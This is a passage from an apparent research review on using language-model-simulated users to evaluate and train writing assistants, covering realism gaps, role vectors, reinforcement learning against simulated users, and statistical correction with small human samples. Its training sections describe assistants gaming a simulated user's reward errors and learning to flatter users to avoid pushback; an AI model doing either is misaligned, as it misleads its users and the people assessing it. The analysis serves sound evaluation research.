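Despite the correlation of 0.70, the simulation identified only the weak assistants and did not reproduce the order of the others. People gave the two small Phi-3 models average interaction ratings of 7.45 and 5.92, and rated the other seven assistants almost the same, with averages between 8.45 and 8.82. The order of those seven may be mostly chance. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their interaction ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of cases.

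Part of the agreement may arise because GPT-4o extracted the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation then had to match. Someone who struggled with a poor assistant might get a profile that mentions frustration and repeated requests, and a simulated user with this profile would then complain to the same assistant. Building each profile from a person's conversation with one assistant and testing it with a different assistant would remove this advantage.

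The judge seems to be a smaller source of error than the simulated conversations. At the group level, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 when it read the real document conversations, compared with 0.70 when it read simulated ones. Dou and colleagues also studied only single sessions, so no assistant could learn from one document to the next. Their results support using simulated users to spot a poor writing assistant, but the study did not test whether an assistant adapts to its user.

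### Cooperative, uniform and easily pleased

The largest comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, in which a customer asks an airline's or a shop's AI agent to change a booking or return an order. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

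The models were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15%. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, added that it did not remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The agent also completed more tasks with most general-purpose models as customers than with people, up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%.

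GPT-5.1 also scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check of the database was not a reliable substitute for people's judgement either, since people judged 71% of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

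Stronger models were not reliably better simulated users. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Newer GPT models tended to do better, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

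Asking the model to behave more realistically did not reliably help either. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

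The participants played customers with assigned goals, and GPT-5 screened out conversations in which they did not play the role well enough. In a check on 51 conversations, this screening rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the screening mostly removed careless or impatient people, the remaining participants resembled a model more than real customers do, and the true gap is larger.

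We can only infer how these faults would affect a writing evaluation, because a customer changing a booking has a more definite goal than someone who wants a better letter. A simulated user that describes the recipient, the tone and every fact in its first message would hide the benefit of an assistant that asks good questions before drafting. One that accepts a mediocre draft with thanks would give the assistant little to learn from. If simulated users write in much the same style whatever their preferences, an assistant has fewer clues for telling them apart than it would with people.

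### How far simulated writers are from real ones

The gap between real and simulated users appears to be even larger in writing than in some other tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took users' goals from 5,000 writing and 5,000 coding conversations in WildChat. They then had 24 models play users pursuing the same goals with one assistant.

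A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. Because this method compares whole populations, it can detect a simulated user that always behaves plausibly but never like the more unusual people. In a check of the clusters, 15 people correctly identified which of three descriptions came from a different cluster 87% of the time.

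The study measured a divergence of 0.02 between two groups of real users in writing. Simulated users diverged from real ones by 0.41 to 0.66 in writing and by 0.25 to 0.61 in coding. The absolute values are hard to interpret because they are larger than the paper's own formulas allow given its other results. In a separate test that is easier to interpret, a simple classifier distinguished real from simulated users with 91% to nearly 100% accuracy, depending on the model.

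Many of the models also behaved like one another, so getting the same result with three simulated users based on different companies' models is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations. Mixing models that behave differently helped slightly. In writing, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a divergence of 0.47 alone and 0.40 when mixed with UserLM-8b, a small model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages.

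UserLM-8b was the closest single model in writing, at 0.41, but it was trained on WildChat, which also supplied the test conversations. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks it scored only 62.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the agent. They blame its limited ability to follow complicated instructions. That limitation would also be a problem in a personalisation experiment, where the simulated user has to act on a specific list of preferences as well as sound like a person.

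### Whether simulated users push back at the right time

A simulated user could object to the assistant as often as people do but for different reasons. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulated users received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. Huang compared how often real and simulated users pushed back, meaning that they disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

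| Pushed back after | Challenge | Endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The first two rows come from the main sample of 1,777 conversations. The Claude models answered only about 200, so their differences are uncertain.

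GPT-6 Luna, the main simulated user in the study, reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, Luna pushed back in 21% of cases where another model judged the assistant's position correct and in 49% where that model judged it incorrect. Real users did so in 19% and 24% of cases. Luna also disputed claims that it was supposed to hold. One real user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

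Luna's apparent indifference to challenges depends partly on how Huang defined pushback. Luna often replied "I meant ...", which Huang counted separately. About half of these replies seem to have restated the same demand, and counting them as pushback would remove more than half of the difference between Luna and people. The finding is also less certain because language models made all the labels and the assistants had not challenged users at random. The contrast between being right and being disagreed with is better supported, since it remained when Huang counted the "I meant" replies as disagreement.

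Showing Luna how real users had replied in similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but did not make it react differently to challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference, mainly because Luna stopped correcting its own position. It still disputed challenges that it considered wrong.

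In writing, the likely problem is an assistant that talks users out of their preferences. Suppose a user wants emails without a closing, and the assistant recommends keeping "Kind regards" because it is more courteous. A person who dislikes closings may insist on leaving it out, but a simulated user that checks whether the advice is sound may give in, and the evaluation would then record a satisfied user. Huang did not test this, and the simulated users had no written list of preferences to defend. A latent preference in the prompt might make them less likely to give in. A researcher can test this by having the assistant argue against a stated preference and counting how often the simulated user gives in.

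### The assistant's role inside the model

One explanation for this politeness is that developers train language models to be assistants, and a prompt to act as a user does not fully override this training. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this conflict between training and prompt in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

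They had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real dialogues twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. If *h*(*d*, user) and *h*(*d*, assistant) are the activations at the start of the two reflections on dialogue *d*, the user-role vector is the average difference

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ_d (*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant))

where *n* is the number of dialogues. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic should largely cancel out and leave what distinguishes the two roles.

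Steering the model, which means adding this vector to its activations while it writes, made its requests shorter and more casual. A judge's score for how much they resembled a real user's messages rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed away, though only moderately, from most of the assistant-like traits the researchers measured, such as being accommodating and cooperative.

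These results show that the model represents the two roles differently and that the difference affects its style, but they do not show that assistant training caused the bias. A preliminary experiment by Mehri and colleagues provides some evidence that it did, since a small Qwen model behaved more like real writers before assistant training than after it.

Steering is not yet a good remedy. Jeong, Lee and colleagues tried it on SimulatorArena's simulated maths students. Strong steering made them express doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 34% for real students and 39% for the unsteered model. It also weakened individual differences. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, steering reduced the similarity to that student's real messages from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5. An evaluation of personalisation depends on these differences, so a generic user that sounds more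 human could make the evaluation worse.

The user role also faded during a conversation, as activation along the vector fell from turn to turn. If this happens in writing too, a simulated user's taste may drift towards the model's default style during a long session. An assistant with the same default style would then seem to be learning when only the user had changed. The no-learning baseline would reveal this, because its scores would improve too. PRELUDE's simulated user should be less prone to this drift, since it starts from a new prompt in every round.

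### Why training makes the faults matter more

Researchers also use simulated users to train assistants, usually by reinforcement learning. The assistant tries out responses, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce responses that score well. A simulated user good enough for comparing assistants may not be good enough for training them.

Let *v*(*y*) be the value of a text *y* to a real person and *e*(*y*) the simulated user's error, so that the simulated score is

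*s*(*y*) = *v*(*y*) + *e*(*y*)

When a researcher compares finished assistants, errors that favour neither side partly cancel out over many texts. Training, however, searches for texts with a high *s*, and some texts score high because the error is large. Suppose an assistant can write either a plain letter worth 7 to the user, which the simulated user scores correctly, or an effusive letter worth 6, which the simulated user scores 2 points too high because of its enthusiasm. Training will favour the effusive letter, with its score of 8, although it is worse for the real user. A longer search can find more such errors. Similarly, an assistant trained to minimise edits can learn the phrases the simulated user favours.

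Even if the reward is accurate, the assistant practises only on the conversations that the simulated user produces. If every simulated user explains itself clearly and cooperates, the assistant never encounters vague requests or one-word complaints, and it may handle them badly when real people make them.

### Training against role-played and fine-tuned users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested the second problem with real people. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user between copies. Two other language models set the reward for every copy by judging how well the assistant had served the user's goal.

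All four simulated users came from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B. Three were role-played. The first had only a prompt to act as a user with a certain goal, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third also received a persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth (trained it further) to reproduce what real users wrote in WildChat.

For the human test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked one based on their own preferences and continued from there, for at least five turns. This is stronger evidence about writing than the customer-service studies provide.

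The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user won 50.6% of the choices against the original, untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play-trained assistant. Participants often described its writing as personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary when they wanted something brief.

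The table compares these results with automatic tests. The first three rows give the judges' average score on a scale from 0 to 100. WildBench is a set of real users' requests, each with a checklist for a good answer.

| Test | Original assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Conversation with the fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
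| Conversation with a second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| WildBench checklist items satisfied | 51.1% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| People's choices won against the original | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that same user, 12 points with the fine-tuned user, and none with people. Testing it only with its training partner would therefore have overstated its gain with people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained at least 20 points with all three simulated users, including one that was trained on later conversations and not used in the assistant's training.

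Testing with a different simulated user therefore exposed part of the problem but still overstated the benefit to people, possibly because the same two judges scored both the training and these tests. An assistant that had learned to get high scores from these judges would keep that advantage whichever simulated user it talked to. On WildBench, which used three other judges, the role-play-trained assistant gained only 2.5 percentage points.

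More realistic role-play helped on WildBench. Starting from real opening messages raised the share of satisfied items to 56.6%, and adding personas raised it to 57.7%, still below the 61.5% for the fine-tuned user. Switching the persona-based user to a newer model more than twice the size gave 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement. By contrast, enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its result from 60.7% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but does not become more like a person unless it also learns from what people write.

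The choice of simulated user mattered most where tasks had no single correct answer. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the simplest role-played user by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, with no significant difference in maths or coding. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, since WildBench's requests come from WildChat, the source of the fine-tuned user's training data. The human test does not have this problem, but the only role-played user Suh and colleagues included in it was the simplest one, so it is unclear whether people would also prefer the fine-tuned user's assistant to one trained with personas.

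They also trained only one assistant of this size with each simulated user. Two training runs with the same simulated user can produce somewhat different assistants, and the uncertainty they report covers the participants' choices but not this variation. Repeating the training would show how much of the 7-point difference comes from the simulated user.

### Simulated preferences as a reward

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, often needs a reward that represents someone's preferences. A simulated user can supply one cheaply, but an assistant trained on it may learn to satisfy a model's imitation of a person. In Suh and colleagues' experiment the reward came from separate judges, so it does not measure this directly, but it shows that unrealistic conversation alone can make the training useless to people. If the simulated user also supplies the reward, its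 errors of judgement add to the problem.

Such experiments can easily give misleading results, since a rising reward may only mean that the assistant has learned what the simulated user it trained with likes. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) took the reward directly from simulated users and found that this produced better assistants than an external judge did, with less computation. It again evaluated the assistants with WildBench's checklists. These are a better test than the reward, but they measure whether a response meets the requirements of a request, not whether a particular person would like it.

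A perfectly realistic simulated user would not necessarily be a good source of reward either. Real users in Huang's study pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, even when the assistant was right. An assistant rewarded for avoiding pushback from such users could learn to flatter them. Luna objects mainly to mistakes, so training with it might improve accuracy more, but it would be a poor test of whether an assistant can hold a correct position that a user dislikes. Researchers need a realistic user to predict how people will react, but to shape an assistant's behaviour they also have to decide which reactions to reward.

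Fine-tuning on real messages is also harder to apply to personalisation than to general helpfulness. A simulated user could learn from WildChat how people in general write to an assistant, but an assistant that adapts to one person needs a simulated user with that person's preferences. Few datasets contain enough feedback from one individual to train on. A model could instead be fine-tuned on many people's conversations and then given one person's preferences in the prompt, but the fine-tuning may weaken its ability to follow them, as UserLM-8b's poor results in customer service suggest.

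## Checking and correcting a simulated user with a small human sample

Few research groups can recruit hundreds of people to evaluate every version of an assistant, but many can collect a hundred human ratings once. With that sample, a researcher can test whether a simulated user is accurate enough to support a particular conclusion. The researcher can also use the sample to correct errors in an average computed from the simulated user's ratings.

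### Four checks

How closely a simulated user must resemble people depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The checks in this table get harder from top to bottom.

| Check | Data needed | Statistic | Claim that a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its stated preference | Its responses to texts with known properties, and people's verdicts on a sample of them | Share of correct responses for each component | A method can learn this preference from a user who follows it consistently |
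| Ranks methods as people do | Human results for several methods on the same tasks | Share of pairs of methods in the same order, or Kendall's tau | People would do better with one method than another, on similar tasks |
| Has the same distribution of responses as people | People's responses to the same drafts | Differences in averages and shares, by method and group | A method saves people about this much work |
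| Matches individuals | Several responses per person, some held back and some repeated | Accuracy, compared with the most common answer and with the person's own consistency | This person would prefer this text |

Checking that a simulated user follows its preference takes very few people. The researcher can write a summary that opens with a question, remove the question from a copy, and count how often the simulated user picks the version that matches its preference. The test should also include drafts that already satisfy the whole preference, because a simulated user that edits them has failed. People are mainly useful for confirming that the edited texts have the features the judge reports.

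For rankings, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of methods that people and the simulated user put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. With only a few methods, a perfect score of 1 is weak evidence. Three methods have six possible orders, so a random ranking would match people's one time in six. The human ranking may also be uncertain, and a pair of methods that people cannot tell apart cannot be used to test the simulated user.

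Comparing the distributions of human and simulated writing shows how much they differ. Gröner and Chiou compared people's revised summaries with GPT-4o's using Mann–Whitney tests, which measure how often a random value from one group exceeds one from the other. For the children's audience, their statistics imply that a person's text was longer than GPT-4o's in only 7% of pairs and easier to read in 31%. If the distributions had matched, both figures would have been about 50%.

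Overall averages can hide errors that cancel out, so the comparison should also cover each method and group of people separately. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, did this for a customer-service agent. They sorted 18 shopping tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

error = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. The error was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Part of it comes from the method. The hardest level consists of tasks that failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those would probably have succeeded in a sixth. New simulated runs would remove this effect, but it can't easily explain the gap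 between the two groups, who did the same tasks.

Matching individuals' answers is the hardest check to pass, and the simulated raters in the studies described earlier fell well short of it. A simulated rater can also partly pass this check and still fail an easier one. For example, if it always predicts the most common answer, it can be right about most individuals but get the distribution of answers badly wrong.

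### Correcting the average

A simulated user with the wrong distribution can still be useful if the researcher measures its error and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people would prefer a new writing method to an old one. Each item is a pair of drafts, one from each method. A simulated rater judges *N* items, and both people and the simulated rater judge another *n*. The estimate of people's win rate for the new method is

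estimate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*h*ⱼ − *s*ⱼ)

where *s* is the simulated judgement and *h* the human one, each 1 if the new method wins and 0 if it loses. The first sum runs over the *N* simulated items and the second over the *n* shared ones. The first average is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias. The result is right on average however poor the simulated rater is. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

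If the two sets of items are independent random samples from the same pool, the variance is

Var(*s*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *s*)/*n*

Simulating more items shrinks only the first term. The second depends on how much the simulated rater's error varies from item to item, so it grows when the rater is too generous on some items and too harsh on others. A rater that is always exactly one point too generous on a ten-point scale adds nothing to the second term, because *h* − *s* never changes.

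### Two worked cases

In both of these invented cases, *N* is 2,000, *n* is 100, and the new method wins 70% of the simulated judgements. Taken at face value, these judgements give a 95% interval of only 0.68 to 0.72 for the win rate.

Suppose the simulated rater and people agree on 75 of the 100 shared items. On 18 items the simulated rater favours the new method and people do not, and on 7 the reverse holds. The average correction is (7 − 18)/100 = −0.11, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. Since *h* − *s* is either −1 or 1 on a quarter of the items and 0 on the rest, its variance is 0.25 − 0.11² = 0.238. The standard error is

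√(0.21/2,000 + 0.238/100) = 0.050

With a win rate of 0.59, an estimate from a hundred human ratings alone would have a standard error of √(0.59 × 0.41/100) = 0.049, and the 2,000 simulated judgements have not reduced it.

Now suppose they agree on 90 items, with the disagreements split 7 and 3.

| | 75% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the simulated rater favours the new method | 18 items | 7 items |
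| Only people favour the new method | 7 items | 3 items |
| Corrected win rate | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Standard error | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 95% interval | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Human ratings needed for the same precision without simulation | 97 | 206 |

At 90% agreement, simulation makes the human sample as informative as one twice its size, and the researcher can conclude that people prefer the new method. At 75%, the interval includes 0.5, so the new method may be no better than the old one. More simulation would not help, because even with an unlimited number of simulated judgements, the sample would be only as informative as about 102 human ratings. Once there are a few thousand simulated judgements, the number of human ratings saved depends almost entirely on how well the simulated rater agrees with people.

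### Giving the simulated rater less weight

The original method can be less precise than human ratings alone, as it is at 75% agreement. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this with a weight λ on the simulated judgements:

estimate = mean human rating + λ × (simulated mean over *N* items − simulated mean over *n* items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human ratings. The best value is Cov(*h*, *s*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*s*)). Suppose the new method also wins 70 of the simulated judgements on the shared items. At 75% agreement, the best λ is 0.49, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 127 human ratings alone. At 90% agreement, the best λ is 0.76, and the equivalent number is about 233.

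*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning such a study. When *N* is much larger than *n*, simulation reduces the number of human ratings needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and simulated ratings. The correlations in the two cases are 0.47 and 0.77, so simulation would save about 23% and 60% of the human ratings. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 0.60 needs about 190 human ratings without simulation. By the paper's exact formula, 2,000 simulated judgements reduce this to about 150 with the weaker simulated rater and 80 with the stronger one.

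The simulated raters in earlier sections would save far fewer human ratings. Zhang and colleagues' untrained judges had rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with annotators. If the ordinary correlations are similar, using these judges would save between 1% and 14% of the human ratings.

Such small gains can disappear because the researcher has to estimate λ from the same few people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed ratings and unlimited simulation, the weighted estimate beats human ratings alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 ratings and 0.24 for 20. Using the same ratings to choose λ and to calculate the estimate also tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. The researcher can address this by choosing λ on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging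 the two estimates, but this raises the thresholds to 0.14 and 0.35.

### Comparing assistants by their scores

Many writing studies measure edit distance instead of asking which draft wins. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends the method to differences between two systems' scores. For edit distance, *h* becomes the number of tokens a person changes in assistant A's draft minus the number they change in B's, and *s* is the same difference for the simulated user.

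The saving then depends on the correlation between these differences. A simulated editor might correctly make more changes to summaries of long articles, whichever assistant wrote them. Its edit distances would correlate well with people's for each assistant, but they might not show which assistant's draft needs less work.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi average the squared correlation over all pairs of systems to measure how much human annotation a metric saves. On six machine-translation datasets, they found that scoring both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. A researcher could use the same average to choose between simulated users, but it does not measure realism. Because squaring removes the sign, a simulated user that reliably preferred the opposite of what people prefer would save as much annotation as one that reliably agreed with them.

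### When the correction is valid

The shared items must be a random sample of the pool that the simulated user judges. If people rate only short emails and the simulated user rates all kinds, the correction applies only to short emails. The researcher also has to finalize the simulated user's prompt before looking at people's ratings of the shared items. Adjusting the prompt until the simulated user agrees with those 100 ratings would make its error look smaller than it is on new items.

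Ratings from the same person are not independent. Suppose ten people rate ten items each, and the simulated rater's errors for the same person correlate at 0.2. The 100 ratings then carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 36, independent ones. Recruiting 50 people for two ratings each would raise the equivalent number to 83.

If an adaptive assistant learned from simulated edits, correcting the ratings of its final drafts doesn't show what it would have learned from people. Estimating that requires treating a whole session as one item. A person works with the assistant for, say, ten rounds, a simulated user with the same preference works through the same ten tasks, and *h* − *s* is the person's total editing minus the simulated user's. This is expensive because 100 shared items now require 100 people, but it corrects for the simulated user's effect on what the assistant learns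 as well as on the ratings.

### Deciding whether a model can replace annotators

Prediction-powered inference requires human data in every study. A researcher who wants to test a model once and then use it alone can instead use the test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It requires at least three people to rate the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

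1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of the model.
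4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people compare two emails and choose A, A and B, while the model chooses A. If the researcher leaves out the person who chose B, the model agrees with both remaining people and the person left out agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. If the researcher leaves out someone who chose A, the model and that person each agree with one of the remaining two people, so they tie.

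The recommended margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 items the model does better than a person on 15, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.80, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.85. With a margin of 0.2 the model clearly wins against this person, but with 0.1 the result is not statistically significant. Researchers should choose and justify the margin before they see the results.

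In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this comparison is the closest to what a simulated rater does.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that the same people rate every item. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. They tested 18 newer models on 20 datasets. With the best prompting technique for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Passing depended mainly on the task, and no model passed on a dataset about persuasion.

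Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell short of that.

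Both tests assume that the raters share a standard that the model can match. In Calderon and colleagues' test, the ideal model for categorical ratings always predicts the majority's choice, so passing the test doesn't show that a model can represent someone who disagrees with the majority. When a user judges an email written for them, there is no panel of raters to compare the model with, because nobody else's opinion counts in the same way. The tests therefore suit a model that judges whether a text opens with a question, or one that simulates raters with an assigned preference that several people can also apply. To check how well a simulated user represents people's own preferences, the researcher has to compare it with each person directly.

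Omar and colleagues also propose two stricter versions of the test. The first runs the test separately for each demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all the groups were pooled, but only one passed in all 13 groups. The second version also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much. This version would suit simulated users, whose responses tend to be more uniform than people's.

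### Recruiting people who judge for themselves

The researcher should recruit people who write the kind of text being tested and let them bring real tasks, because only people applying their own taste can show whether an assistant suits them. Someone who has to send an email has a reason to care about its tone. If the simulated users will work from written profiles, participants should describe their preferences before seeing any drafts, since the drafts could influence their descriptions.

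Participants shouldn't know which method wrote which draft, and they should be able to choose "no preference". They should also judge a few pairs twice, preferably weeks apart, to measure how consistent their judgements are. A separate attention check, such as a draft with an obviously missing paragraph, can identify careless participants without excluding people who leave a good draft unchanged.

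Assigned preferences are still useful for diagnosing why a simulated user fails. If the simulated user matches people who follow an assigned list but not people who follow their own taste, the problem is probably in the written profile. If it matches neither group, the problem is more likely in how the model edits or judges.

### Repeating the evaluation with other models

Repeating a simulation with a second model as the user costs much less than recruiting people. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model simulating the customer, GPT-4o's success rate as the agent ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who tested one assistant with the first customer and a different assistant with the second could have mistaken this difference for an improvement in the assistant.

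Researchers should test every assistant with the same set of simulated users. If changing the user model raises all the assistants' scores by a similar amount, their ranking is reliable even though the absolute scores are not.

The researcher should also use different model families for the simulated user and the judge, and can test how much the choice of models matters by running all four combinations of two user models and two judge models. If an assistant scores highest only when the judge is from its own family, the judge is probably biased towards that family. If it scores highest with only one of the simulated users, it may have learned patterns specific to that model.

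After correction with the same human sample, two simulated users should give similar estimates of people's win rate, even if their uncorrected results differ widely. Some agreement is inevitable because both corrections use the same human ratings, but a large remaining gap suggests a mistake, such as using items rated by both people and the simulated users that don't represent the pool. A researcher who wants to keep only the better simulated user should choose it using separate pilot ratings.

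### What to report

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their annotators, justify the margin and report how well people agree with each other. A study with simulated users needs some further details:

- the exact model and prompt for the assistant, the simulated user and the judge, and which roles share a model
- the full preference lists or profiles, with results for each
- how many people took part, whether they followed their own or assigned preferences, and how many the researcher excluded and why
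- whether the assistant learned from people's responses or people only judged its output
- the uncorrected simulated result, the result from people alone and the corrected estimate, the last two with confidence intervals
- the results for every simulated user tried, including those that contradict the main finding

For choices between two texts, the most useful addition is one line giving the number of shared items on which both the simulated rater and people chose the new method, only the simulated rater did, only people did, and neither did. In the case with 75% agreement and 70 simulated wins among the shared items, these counts are 52, 18, 7 and 23. With these counts, *N* and the simulated win rate, a reader can recalculate the correction, the best weight and the approximate standard error.
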